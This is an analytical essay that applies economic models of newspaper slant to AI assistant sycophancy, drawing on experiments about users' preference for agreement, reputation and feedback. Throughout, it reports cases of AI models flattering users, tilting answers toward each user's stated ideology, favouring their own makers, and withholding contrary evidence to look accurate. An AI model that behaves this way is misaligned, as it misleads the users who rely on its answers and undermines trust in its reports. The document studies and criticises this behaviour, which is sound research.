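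To recover all the evidence, the reader has to pool the facts from both papers, because averaging their conclusions isn't enough. If the evidence were 4, the rivals would report 0 and 6, which average to 3, but the pooled facts would still give 4. Pooling recovers everything only if neither paper invents anything and each prints everything the other omits.

When all readers share a belief, a second newspaper doesn't improve accuracy, because both newspapers leave out the same facts. Mullainathan and Shleifer therefore conclude that disagreement among readers does more for accuracy than competition does. Their example is the Monica Lewinsky affair, in which the left-wing press gathered material that excused President Clinton and the right-wing press gathered material against him. A diligent reader of both could assemble a fairly complete picture, though Mullainathan and Shleifer treat this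 reader as hypothetical.

### Which assumptions hold for AI assistants

Chatbots, like newspapers, can easily slant by omission. In the experiment reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, an ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes research in which a chatbot that never states a falsehood could still draw a user deeper into a mistaken belief by choosing which truths to mention.

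Price competition applies only partly to assistants, because many people use them for free. Free assistants would behave as they do on Hotelling's line. In the divided market above, two would both report 0 and four would settle at −1 and 1, still well inside −3 and 3. But if everyone believes 8, free assistants report 2, as newspapers do, because any other report loses users. Making assistants free therefore removes the reason to polarize but not the reason to flatter. Companies that compete on subscription prices still have both reasons.

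The biggest difference is that an assistant's conversations are private. A newspaper prints one report for all its readers, so it has to decide whom to please. An assistant that knows what each user believes can give each user the report they like best. The person who believes 8 gets 2, and the person who believes −8 gets −2.

Each user is then a separate audience with a single set of beliefs, so the shared-belief result applies to every subject, including politics. If all companies can personalize, they will offer a given user the same tilt, and competition will only lower the price. The tilt is milder than the rival newspapers' slant, averaging 1 instead of 3, because no company gains by going beyond what the user wants. But a second assistant that knows the user equally well leaves out the same facts as the first, so consulting both no longer recovers the truth.

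Current models do adjust to the user in this way. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports tests in which models were given a short biography of the user. Every model with enough data gave more liberal answers to political questions when the biography identified the user as liberal, and more conservative answers when it identified the user as conservative. Stated ideology had a much larger effect than race, gender, age or education. Even without a biography, replacing one side's preferred term with the other's reversed the side the model took in 16.9% of comparisons among models whose weights anyone can download. Memory may add to the effect, since long conversations can lead a model to mirror a user's views (Zewe, *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*).

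These results show that a single company can supply many slants at once. They don't show that companies designed their models to do so, or that users would leave if the models stopped. They also suggest a partial defense that newspaper readers lack. If an assistant brings up different facts for different people, a user may be able to collect both sets by asking the same question twice with opposite hints.

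The newspaper model also has only one subject and one report, whereas a person chooses an assistant for everything at once. Someone who chooses it mainly for programming may put up with political answers they dislike. The company then has little to gain or lose from slanting those answers, at least with that user.

Whether users share beliefs or are divided also depends on the subject. Users disagree about immigration, but most people who submit a poem or a business plan hope that it is good. Nearly all users would like answers about themselves to be somewhat kinder than the evidence supports. The model therefore predicts that every company's assistant will praise users too much, whatever political slant the companies adopt and even if the assistants know nothing about individual users.

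Users can also test many of an assistant's answers by acting on them, though this is easier with tax forms or code than with political opinions. In the model, being able to test an answer means a larger χ. The reader who believes 8 would want a report of 0.5 if χ were 15 instead of 3, and a report of 4 if it were 1. Two studies that Cheng and Reshidi cite show some sign of this pattern. One found more sycophancy on matters of opinion than on questions with an objective answer. In the other, models adopted a self-described expert's wrong answer more often in international law than in elementary mathematics.

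Acting on an answer helps only if users notice the slant and consider it when choosing an assistant. Mullainathan and Shleifer assume that readers have a fair idea of how slanted each paper is, but this assumption is doubtful for AI. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) describes experiments with two kinds of chatbot, equally biased in opposite directions. Participants saw the one that validated their views as unbiased and the one that disagreed with them as biased. People who can't see slant toward their own views won't count it against an assistant, so χ would be closer to zero and companies could close much more than a quarter of the gap.

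Users do seem to have some limit on how much sycophancy they like. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, participants found a chatbot instructed to be extra sycophantic slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The model predicts this when slant goes past a person's favorite point. The result fits a positive χ, but it doesn't show how large χ is or whether people objected to the slant itself or to a fawning manner.

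### The test on American newspapers

The main evidence that news follows its audience comes from Gentzkow and Shapiro's *What Drives Media Slant* (2010). To measure slant without relying on anyone's opinion of a newspaper, they compared newspapers' language with that of politicians.

In the 2005 record of Congress, the researchers found 1,000 phrases that one party used far more than the other. Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. For each phrase, the researchers estimated how its use varied with the politics of a member's constituency. They then used these estimates to score 433 daily newspapers, which had 74% of national daily circulation. Each paper's score was an estimate of how Republican a member of Congress would be if they used the phrases as the paper did. The Washington Post used "estate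 tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax", and the more conservative Washington Times used it 1.3 times as often. The researchers searched the papers' news stories and excluded opinion pieces where possible.

To measure demand, they looked at where 290 of the newspapers sold. Within a metropolitan area, newspapers with more Republican language sold relatively better in zip codes where more political donations went to Republicans. They used these sales to estimate each newspaper's most profitable slant. Moving one standard deviation away from that slant would cost the average newspaper about 18% of its variable profit, although this estimate is imprecise. The average newspaper was already close to its most profitable slant.

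They then asked what explained the differences between papers. Within a state, the politics of potential readers accounted for 22% of the variation in measured slant, while the owner's identity accounted for about 4%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The correlation in slant between papers with the same owner was 0.29, but it fell to 0.09 after adjusting for the state and how the local market voted.

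The 22% figure probably understates how much of the difference between papers readers' politics account for, because the measure is noisy. When the researchers applied it to members of Congress, whose politics they could measure independently, it captured 37% of the variation, which suggests that about 63% of the measured differences between papers are also noise. If the same is true within states, readers' politics would account for roughly 60% of the real differences.

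Newspapers can also change what their readers think, which would produce the same match between a paper's slant and its readers' politics. To check this, Gentzkow and Shapiro predicted each market's politics from how often people there had attended church in earlier decades, which a newspaper's slant is unlikely to have affected. Using these predictions barely changed the estimated effect of readers on slant. Local journalists' own views did not seem to be the cause either. Stories from papers' Washington bureaus, whose staff typically live in the capital, followed the politics of the home market about as closely as the rest of the paper did.

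This is good evidence for one part of the newspaper model, that publishers fit their slant to their customers, but it doesn't test the effect of competition. Only a handful of the newspapers had a rival in the same city, and the researchers treated every newspaper as a local monopoly, so they couldn't observe whether rivals move apart to −3 and 3. Their index also compares newspapers with one another and not with the truth, so it can't detect a slant that all of them share, which the model predicts when readers agree.

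The small role of owners may not carry over to AI. Gentzkow and Shapiro caution that owners may still influence coverage of subjects in which they have a strong interest. They cite a study that found newspapers covered the 1996 Telecommunications Act more favorably when their parent companies stood to gain from it. Users also ask AI models about the companies that make them. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) measures whether models play down controversies about their own makers, on a scale where 1 means as favorable as possible to the maker and as harsh as possible to its rivals. xAI's models scored 0.15. The paper also cites research that traces part of the political difference between models to the ideology of their creators.

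One reason to expect more influence from owners in AI than in newspapers is that an AI company sells the same model everywhere. A newspaper chain that imposed one slant on both Texas and Massachusetts would lose readers in at least one of them, but an AI company faces no such pressure from local markets. If users choose mainly on ability, the company can build its own views into the model without losing many users. Personalization works against this by moving answers toward each user's views.

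### Does anyone want confirmation for its own sake?

The most obvious complaint about the model is that it assumes much of what it explains. Newspapers slant because readers like slant, and a suitable φ can account for almost any amount of it. But the model also implies that competition leaves a shared slant untouched and pushes rivals beyond their most extreme readers. Neither result is simply assumed, and either could turn out to be false.

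The psychological evidence for the assumption is also indirect. Mullainathan and Shleifer cite research showing that people remember information better and find it more credible when it fits their beliefs. Neither finding shows that they enjoy it more. A reader who finds a report more credible because it fits their beliefs may want only the truth and be mistaken about where to get it. The chatbot experiments suggest the same, since participants who think a validating chatbot is unbiased presumably don't believe they are choosing it for comfort.

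Slant can arise even when readers don't want their views confirmed. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's *Media Bias and Reputation*, it arises because readers who want accurate news judge a source's quality partly by whether it fits what they already expect. In Cheng and Reshidi's model, sycophancy arises because users check surprising answers more often than expected ones. The difference matters for policy because competition and independent evidence can both reduce slant in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, but no pattern of checking by users makes truthful answers the company's best strategy in Cheng and Reshidi's.

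People may also choose different sources because they need different information. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) summarizes work by Perego and Yuksel, who found that competition can increase disagreement by leading media companies to specialize in issues on which their audiences' preferences differ. A farmer and a nurse who follow different news about the same budget may form different opinions of it, even if none of that news is slanted. It would be hard to tell from sales figures alone whether people chose a source for this reason or because they wanted to be agreed with.

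The model is also puzzling because it assumes that readers understand the slant well enough to dislike it and still enjoy the report. A reader who knows the newspaper's rule can undo the slant. In the shared-belief example, the newspaper reports 2 plus three-quarters of whatever the evidence shows, so a reader who sees a report of 2 can work out that the evidence was 0. People do enjoy compliments they know are exaggerated, so the assumption isn't absurd, but it seems more plausible for praise of a poem than for a medical question, where the user needs the answer and presumably wants it to be right.

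Whether the slanted outcome harms the people who choose it also depends on whether their taste for confirmation is real. If it is, the reader who believes 8 and gets a report of 2 is 16 better off than with an honest report. The market has then given people what they want, though their neighbors may still suffer from how they vote. If the reader wanted accuracy all along and mistook agreement for it, φ drops out of the calculation and the same report leaves the reader 12 worse off. Only the second case is a pandering equilibrium, but the newspapers' sales would be the same in both.

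## Measuring whether users reward agreement

An AI company's user numbers, like newspaper sales, don't show whether people are choosing the product because it agrees with them. Experiments can test this better by giving similar people the same model with different instructions about how much to agree. In some experiments people clearly preferred the more agreeable assistant, while in others extra agreement had no effect on demand or slightly reduced it. This apparent conflict arises mostly because the researchers compared different assistants, and partly because they measured preference in different ways.

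### What each measure of preference can miss

Ratings are the easiest measure to collect. Users usually score an answer before they find out whether it was right, so a high score can mean that they liked being agreed with or that they thought the answer was correct. Average ratings can also rise because unhappy users leave. If 80 users rate an assistant 4 out of 5 and 20 rate it 2, the average is 3.6. If an update drives away the 20 and doesn't change how satisfied the other 80 are, the average rises to 4.0.

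In a head-to-head vote, a person picks the better of two answers. This avoids the problem that some people score generously and others harshly. But the vote comes just as early as a score would, and it doesn't show whether the voter would have minded getting the other answer.

Researchers can also ask people whether they would use the assistant again. Saying yes commits them to nothing, and people who have just had a pleasant conversation may overstate their interest. An *incentivized* choice reduces this problem because researchers act on some of the answers, which gives participants a reason to answer truthfully. Even so, choosing an assistant for one more short chat is very different from choosing one for a year.

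Retention, the share of users still active after some period, measures what people actually do. But people also stay out of habit or because the assistant remembers their projects, and some stay because they never discovered that its advice was bad. Measuring willingness to pay lets a company compare how much users value agreement with how much they value, say, faster answers. But it has the same weakness as ratings, since a user who mistakes flattery for good advice will pay for it.

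Telling people the correct answer before they rate an AI's response can help separate the two motives. Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026), in *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, registered a plan for such an experiment with 800 Americans. Participants answer multiple-choice questions, see an AI's answer to each and rate it based on the kind of answers they want from an assistant. Half learn the correct answer before rating and half afterwards. If people who know they were wrong still rate the AI's wrong answers higher when those answers match their own, they want agreement for its own sake. The smallest effect in the team's pilot was large, at 0.62 standard deviations, but the registration doesn't give its direction.

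### Arena votes and Llama 4

On the website Arena, users vote between two anonymous answers to their own prompt. A model that wins about 64% of its contests against a rival is rated 100 points higher. Voters tend to favor long and heavily formatted answers, so a company that tunes a model to win votes can end up with one that writes this way. To correct for this preference, Arena introduced *style control* in 2024, a statistical adjustment that estimates how much length, headings, lists and bold text add to a model's chance of winning and removes that amount from its rating. If a model wins 64% of its contests against a rival overall, but only half of those in which both answers have the same length and formatting, the adjustment removes its 100-point lead.

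In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download, and advertised a rating that put it second on Arena. The rating belonged to an experimental version that people could not download, which was tuned for conversation and gave long, chatty answers full of emoji. Arena's operators said Meta should have made clearer that it had customized that version to appeal to human preferences. When they later ranked the downloadable version, it came 32nd.

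The two versions may have differed in more than manner, and the episode doesn't show that the tuned one was less truthful. But it suggests that a company can raise a model's leaderboard score a great deal by tuning it to what voters like. The same month, OpenAI withdrew an update that test users had liked, which suggests that ratings from a company's own users can mislead it in the same way.

Style control would not have detected flattery, because two answers can have the same length and number of bullet points while one endorses the user's business plan and the other points out its fatal flaw. Adjusting for agreement would be harder than adjusting for length, because users are often right, and an assistant should agree with them when they are.

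### Experiments in which people preferred agreement

The best-known experiments are about quarrels. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,405 Americans for *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In one experiment, 800 of them recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight rounds with an AI that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. The other 1,605 imagined being a person whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict, and read a single affirming or disapproving reply.

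After the live conversations, people who talked to the affirming version rated its answers 9% higher. They were also 13% more inclined to return with similar questions, a difference of 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. They trusted the AI's competence and integrity more. They were about one point more convinced that they had been in the right, and less willing to apologize or make amends. In a separate test, a warm, human-like style did not change people's intention to return, so the affirmation seems to have mattered more than the tone.

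Participants often described the affirming AI as objective, fair or honest, so their wish to return to it may have come partly from misjudging its quality.

The live experiment compared an affirming AI with one that the researchers had told to be critical but polite, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval. The affirming version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do, so the experiment can't show whether people would like more sycophancy than they already get.

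The same paper's widely quoted figure, that AI models affirmed users' actions "49% more often" than humans did, is almost certainly a difference in percentage points. The usual reading of it as a relative increase understates the gap. The paper's chart of general advice questions labels each model with its difference from a human rate of 39%, and The Decoder reads those labels as 38 to 55 percentage points. The average difference was 48 points, so models affirmed users about 87% of the time, whereas a 49% relative increase would give only about 58%. On posts where Reddit users had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, the human rate was zero and the models' was 51%, so a relative increase can't be calculated. These rates count only replies that clearly affirmed or rejected the user's action, which a typical model gave less than a third of the time on the advice questions.

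People also enjoy it when a chatbot agrees with them about politics. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) summarizes three experiments by Steve Rathje and colleagues on subjects such as gun control and abortion. Participants talked to a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or one with no special instructions. They enjoyed the validating chatbot more, and it made their views 2.68 percentage points more extreme than those of a control group. The chatbot without special instructions had no significant effect on extremity.

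Participants also overlooked bias in their own favor, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, so an assistant that disagrees may lose users who sincerely want a fair source. In the third experiment, which separated validation from the selection of facts, validation made conversations enjoyable, while one-sided facts made views more extreme. If that holds more widely, a company could give people much of what they enjoy without slanting the evidence.

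*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral option, which the quarrel experiments lacked. In the study, 500 people tried three unlabeled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, all with the same instructions on tone. When asked which they most wanted to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. These people tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who picked the challenging one more often said that it gave the most objective advice. This is some evidence that people like agreement itself, since those who thought they were getting the best advice would presumably have given that as their reason.

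The result also suggests that a lone flatterer in the two-company game would get about 55 of 100 users, if everyone who rejected the sycophantic chatbot would have chosen a candid company. That is fewer than the 60 in the invented example, but both companies would still flatter. However, the participants chose after short conversations, before they could see how any advice turned out.

Another of the team's experiments divided 1,364 people among the three chatbots and a group without AI. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. Throughout, people with the sycophantic version found it more helpful than people with the neutral version found theirs, and they felt increasingly understood by it, so the appeal isn't just novelty. But they reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions, 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale.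 Few users would trace such a change to their chatbot, so it probably wouldn't affect ratings or willingness to pay. The experiment doesn't measure retention, because the researchers set how often people used the chatbots.

### Experiments in which extra agreement gained nothing

The main evidence on the other side comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by the economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann. Their 1,500 participants each made ten of 30 decisions, such as dividing money with a stranger, investing savings or estimating a tax bill. They first said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away, talked for a few minutes with a chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT, or talked with a version instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

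Without a chat, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up about 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth, even though 62% of the arguments it raised favored the user's side. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected the gap to grow. The more sycophantic version, with 77% of its arguments on the user's side, left the gap about the same as with no chat.

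People who had used the ordinary chatbot were also more accurate on questions with a correct answer, by 0.12 standard deviations. Moving closer together wouldn't by itself show better decisions, since both groups could converge on a mistake.

After each conversation, participants said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later task, and the researchers acted on one of these choices for a random 1% of participants. About 65% wanted the same one again. The more sycophantic version lowered this figure by 1.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The drops in usefulness and enjoyment mentioned earlier were tiny, at 0.07 and 0.03 points on five-point scales, but they are harder to attribute to chance. Half the chats used GPT-4o and half used the newer GPT-5.2, which raised demand by 5.6 percentage points. For these tasks, at least, a better model mattered much more to users than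 a change in how much it agreed with them.

An experiment like this would be less informative if its ordinary chatbot were unusually candid. To check, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's side than against it. About three-quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot, and none was as sycophantic as the stronger version. They also found no upward trend in sycophancy since 2024. This comparison covers only the first reply to a scripted message, so it would miss a model that starts out balanced and gives in when the user pushes back.

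*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of one model that differed in how much they agreed with users. One had no special instructions, one was told to be mildly sycophantic, one was told to be strongly sycophantic, and an "objective" version was told to put accuracy first while remaining respectful. In a test where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version ended up right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the one with no special instructions and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one.

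The researchers then had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. The objective version scored 0.64 points lower than the ordinary one for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust, on five-point scales. It also scored 0.78 lower for respect, despite its instructions. Neither sycophantic version did significantly better or worse than the ordinary one.

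So people marked down the most reliable version and gave the least reliable one about the same ratings as the ordinary model. They had little chance to notice the difference in reliability, because policy opinions are harder to check than the test questions. The experiment also can't show whether they disliked the disagreement itself or the way the model expressed it. With only about 50 people per version, it couldn't have detected a drop as small as the one in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment.

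### A preferred level of agreement

The experiments conflict much less than their headlines suggest. Cheng and colleagues compared ordinary sycophancy with disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with stronger sycophancy. People preferred ordinary sycophancy in both comparisons, as we would expect if demand rises with agreement up to a preferred level and falls beyond it.

A simple demand curve can produce both results. Let *x* be the percentage of an assistant's arguments that support the user's side, and suppose that the percentage of people who would use it again is

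67 − (*x* − 68)²/30

| Assistant | Arguments for the user's side | Would use it again |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 38% | 37.0% |
| Neutral | 50% | 56.2% |
| Ordinary | 62% | 65.8% |
| Extra sycophantic | 77% | 64.3% |

The argument shares for the last two assistants come from Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, and the curve is drawn to reproduce the 1.5-point fall between them. The other numbers are invented. Someone who compared the critical assistant with the ordinary one would conclude that agreement raises demand by 28.8 points, but comparing the ordinary one with the extra sycophantic one would lead them to conclude that agreement lowers it.

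Many other curves would fit. The preferred level could be below 62%, in which case ordinary assistants already agree more than people like. Naveed and Fain's results suggest that the curve may be nearly flat at the top. The preferred level probably varies by subject. People may want more support in a quarrel with a friend than in working out a tax bill. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were keener to consult the AI on complex questions and on those with a correct answer than on moral ones.

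Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that researchers use "sycophancy" to mean excessive praise, agreeing with false claims and withholding corrections. People could easily want more of one of these and less of another, so a single curve is a simplification.

Users' opposite preferences can also partly cancel out in an average. Demand would fall by the same 1.5 points if 45% of users became 10 points more likely to return and the other 55% became 10.9 points less likely. A company choosing one personality for everyone would have no reason to add flattery, but a company that could tell the two groups apart would add it for the first group. The choices among three chatbots suggest that tastes differ, since more than four in ten people did not choose the sycophantic one.

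If most users do prefer the same level of agreement, competition pushes companies toward that level and no further. On the curve above, an assistant at 38% gains users by agreeing more and one at 77% by agreeing less, so companies that compete only on agreement would all end up at 68%. Training on user feedback could bring a model to the same level without anyone at the company choosing it. This would explain why Conlon and Schwardmann found no trend toward more sycophancy.

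But stopping there doesn't mean that users are well served. An assistant at 68% gives about two-thirds of its arguments to whichever side the user takes, and a company that became more balanced on its own would lose customers. This could still be a pandering equilibrium, depending on how much better off people would be with candid assistants. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment can't show that because it had no candid version. Its chatbots brought people's views closer together when they raised more opposing arguments, so the ordinary chatbot may have been better than no advice but worse than a candid adviser.

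### Users who expect flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the convergence occurs because people behave, on average, like the sophisticated users in their model. Suppose assistants usually rate a user's idea 10 points too high, and users know this. An assistant whose actual estimate of an idea is 60 out of 100 gives it 70, and the user reads the 70 as 60. If a more sycophantic assistant gives the same idea 80, the user subtracts the usual 10 and ends up at 70. Users therefore learn from ordinary sycophantic advice, but flattery beyond what they are used to still misleads them.

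This fits the finding that the stronger version weakened convergence. It also fits the finding that participants who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less, perhaps because they had learned what to expect, though frequent users may differ in other ways. The researchers looked for rival explanations and found little support for them. For example, longer chats were not associated with more convergence, and flattery did not seem to make criticism easier to accept.

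People can recognize flattery in some conditions. In an experiment reported in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic as 2.32 standard deviations more sycophantic than less sycophantic ones, a very large difference. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examined discussions on Reddit's ChatGPT forum and found users who tested the assistant by proposing deliberately weak ideas or by comparing its answers with a rival's. Some then wrote instructions to make it more critical. People who post about flattery are probably better at spotting it than most, and the forum also included people who sought affirmation because they were isolated or in distress.

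Discounting seems to work less well in personal conflicts. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, some participants believed a reply came from a person and others believed it came from an AI. Those who believed it came from an AI trusted it less, but it swayed them just as much. Distrusting AI in general evidently doesn't replace knowing which way a particular answer leans, and someone who thinks an affirming reply is objective has no reason to discount it.

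Users who discount flattery create a problem for an honest company. If its assistant gives an idea an accurate score of 60, users accustomed to inflated scores will read it as 50. They will be too pessimistic about the idea and may also be offended, while a rival's inflated 70 leaves them with the right impression. The honest company can't win customers through candor until users learn that its scores need no correction.

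## Adding reputation and fact-checking

Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value when asked what they expect of AI. But even if every user wanted only the truth, companies could still gain by pandering, because users can rarely observe a source's quality directly and have to judge it by its answers.

In Gentzkow and Shapiro's economic model in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), a source that wants to look accurate agrees with its audience too often. In Cheng and Reshidi's model of AI assistants, a company that wants to look accurate exaggerates instead, unless users check surprising answers more often than expected ones.

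### Why agreement looks like accuracy

Suppose a user wants to know whether A or B is true and gives A a 70% chance. The user thinks the source is equally likely to be perfect or to be an ordinary one whose evidence points the right way 60% of the time.

A perfect source will say A 70% of the time. An ordinary source that honestly reports its evidence will say A 54% of the time, either because A is true and the evidence is right (0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42) or because B is true and the evidence is wrong (0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12). If the source says A, the chance that it is perfect rises from 50% to 0.70/(0.70 + 0.54), or 56%. If it says B, the chance falls to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.46), or 39%.

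The user is reasoning correctly. Poor sources contradict a well-founded belief more often than perfect ones do, so a contradiction is evidence that the source is poor.

An ordinary source that profits from a good reputation therefore has a reason to say A when its evidence points to B. It can't always say A, because then only perfect sources would say B, and an ordinary source could pass as perfect by saying B. In equilibrium it misreports about 35% of the evidence that points to B. It then says A 70% of the time, as a perfect source does, so neither answer changes the user's opinion of it.

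In general, if the user gives the favored answer a chance *p* and the ordinary source is right with probability *q*, the misreported share is

(2*p* − 1)(1 − *q*) / (*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*))

*Media Bias in the Marketplace* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone, 2014) derives this formula and shows that misreporting rises with the user's confidence and falls with the source's accuracy. The formula doesn't include the chance that the source is perfect, so even a slight chance is enough to cause misreporting. Unlike the sophisticated users in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, users here can't fully correct for the tilt by discounting it, because they can no longer tell from an answer of A which way the evidence pointed.

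Whether this hurts the user depends on how good the ordinary source is. A source that is right 60% of the time is a worse guide than the user's own 70% hunch, so tilting its reports toward A raises its accuracy to 63% by the user's estimate. Gentzkow and Shapiro rule this case out by assuming that the source's evidence is better than the user's hunch. If the source starts out right 80% of the time, tilting makes it misreport 21% of contrary evidence, and its overall accuracy falls to 78%. Its accuracy rises to 84% when the user's hunch is correct but falls to 63% when the hunch is wrong, which is when the user most needs good advice.

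Pandering can hurt the source too. Gentzkow and Shapiro prove that if perfect sources are rare enough, forcing ordinary ones to report honestly would raise their profits, because users would value the reports more and would barely change their opinions of which sources are perfect. But a source that can't commit to honesty in advance will still be tempted to misreport whenever its evidence is unwelcome. Pandering can therefore persist in equilibrium even though nobody prefers confirmation for its own sake.

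### How feedback restores honesty

Now suppose the user learns the truth soon after hearing the answer. A wrong answer proves the source is ordinary. A correct answer raises the chance that the source is perfect to 1/(1 + 0.6), or 0.625, whether the answer was A or B. The source therefore gains no extra reputation by agreeing with the user.

Suppose too that the ordinary source bases its view only on its evidence. When the evidence points to B, the source thinks B is 60% likely. Saying B then earns an expected 0.6 × 0.625 = 0.375, while saying A earns 0.4 × 0.625 = 0.25, so it says B.

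Feedback can make the source report honestly even when it isn't certain to arrive. Suppose the source's reward is the user's estimate of the chance that the source is perfect. By saying A against the evidence, the source gains 0.17 if the truth stays hidden and loses 0.125 if it comes out. The source therefore does best by being honest once the chance of feedback reaches about 58%. Below that, it misreports less as feedback becomes more likely.

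| Chance that the user learns the truth | Share of contrary evidence misreported |
|---|---|
| 0% | 35% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 30% | 21% |
| 58% or more | 0% |

A better source needs less policing. If it is right 80% of the time, a 21% chance of feedback is enough.

However, this only works if the truth comes out before the source is rewarded. A company that trains on immediate ratings is close to the top row of the table, even on questions whose answers will eventually become known. A company that tracks whether users stay for a year is further down, if users can connect a bad outcome with the advice.

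### Independent competitors as a source of feedback

Competitors can provide the missing feedback. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's version, one outlet breaks a story, and the others then learn the truth and report it to protect their own reputations. The more outlets there are, the more likely a reader is to see at least one of these reports.

Suppose a reader has a 10% chance of learning the truth anyway and, failing that, a 60% chance of reading a competitor's report. The chance of feedback is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6, or 64%, which is enough to keep the first outlet honest. If one company owns all the outlets and readers judge them as a group, the others will confirm the first report, because contradicting it would reveal that the group is ordinary. The chance of feedback stays at 10% and misreporting at 31%, however many outlets the company owns.

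In the newspaper model, by contrast, a second newspaper didn't help readers who all held the same belief. The models differ because readers who enjoy confirmation don't punish a newspaper that a competitor proves wrong, while readers who want accuracy do.

AI assistants may not correct one another this well. The competitors in the model know the truth, but a second assistant may have been trained on much the same data and received the same hint from the user. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows how an assistant can create a false sense of verification without saying anything untrue, by offering only examples that fit the user's hypothesis. A second such assistant would add more examples without testing the hypothesis. Still, *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found that people who consulted additional AI sources tended to be more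 accurate, though they may also have been more careful in other ways.

Personalization removes another incentive to be honest, which comes from giving the same answer to people who disagree. Suppose half of an outlet's readers think A is 70% likely and the other half think B is 70% likely. Reporting either one raises the outlet's standing with one half to 0.56 and lowers it with the other to 0.39, so the outlet gains nothing by slanting and reports honestly. (Gentzkow and Shapiro also find an equilibrium in which the two groups read different outlets, each slanted toward its own readers.) An assistant that answers in private can say A to one user and B to another, and raise its standing with both.

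### Evidence from forecasts and television

Gentzkow and Shapiro's evidence on feedback comes mainly from forecasting. Weather forecasters, whose audience can see the next day whether they were right, are very reliable. When they give a 20% chance of rain, it rains about 20% of the time. But people also act on weather forecasts, and they may want accuracy more when a mistake would have serious consequences.

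Sports predictions are a better test because fans care a great deal about the result but usually have little at stake. After adjusting for the betting odds, sports editors at The New York Times picked the Giants more often than average between 1994 and 2000, and the Jets, the other local football team, less often. If readers simply wanted to hear that their teams would win, the editors should have favored both.

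Financial analysts also fit the pattern. Their earnings forecasts are more optimistic for companies with volatile earnings, where mistakes are harder to spot. Some researchers also find that the bias shrinks as the earnings announcement approaches. Another explanation for the first finding is that analysts flatter companies in return for information.

To test the effect of competition, Gentzkow and Shapiro used data on 74 local television stations from the month before the 2000 US presidential election. They scored each station's imbalance by taking George W. Bush's share of the two candidates' speaking time, subtracting one-half and squaring the result. A 60–40 split scores 0.01, and giving all the time to one candidate scores 0.25. Each additional local news broadcast in a market was associated with a score about 0.006 lower, roughly a third of a standard deviation. Adjusting for region,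 population and income made little difference. But markets with more broadcasts may differ in other ways, and a station can give candidates equal time without reporting accurately.

*Competition and Bias* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2010) provides stronger evidence that competition itself affects bias. The study covers 15 mergers of brokerage firms, after which the merged firms often dismissed one of two analysts covering the same company. Each affected company lost about one analyst, and the remaining forecasts became more optimistic by 0.15% of the share price, compared with an average bias of nearly 3%. The effect was larger for companies with five analysts or fewer. The analysts were optimistic mainly because the companies they covered wanted good forecasts, so the study shows that competitors can restrain bias but not that concern for reputation caused the restraint.

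### A company that wants to look as good as advertised

Cheng and Reshidi start from how AI companies advertise. A company may announce that its model can prove the Riemann hypothesis, but a user with a legal question learns very little from this about how well the model knows the law. The company would like the model to look as reliable in law as in mathematics.

Their model concerns questions with a numerical answer. In the diet example from the definition of sycophancy, the user expects the diet to do nothing. Suppose the true effect varies around that expectation with a standard deviation of 10 kg. The user doesn't know whether the assistant is as reliable on diets as advertised or weaker. Either kind of assistant would combine its evidence with the user's expectation, giving more weight to better evidence. In Cheng and Reshidi's illustration, the evidence gets a weight of 0.97 if the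 assistant is as reliable as advertised and 0.3 if it is weaker. If the evidence points to a loss of 10 kg, the honest estimate is 9.7 kg from the assistant as advertised and 3 kg from the weaker one.

The better model's honest answers are therefore bolder, with a standard deviation of 9.8 kg instead of 5.5 kg. They are also closer to the truth, with a typical error of 1.7 kg instead of 8.4 kg.

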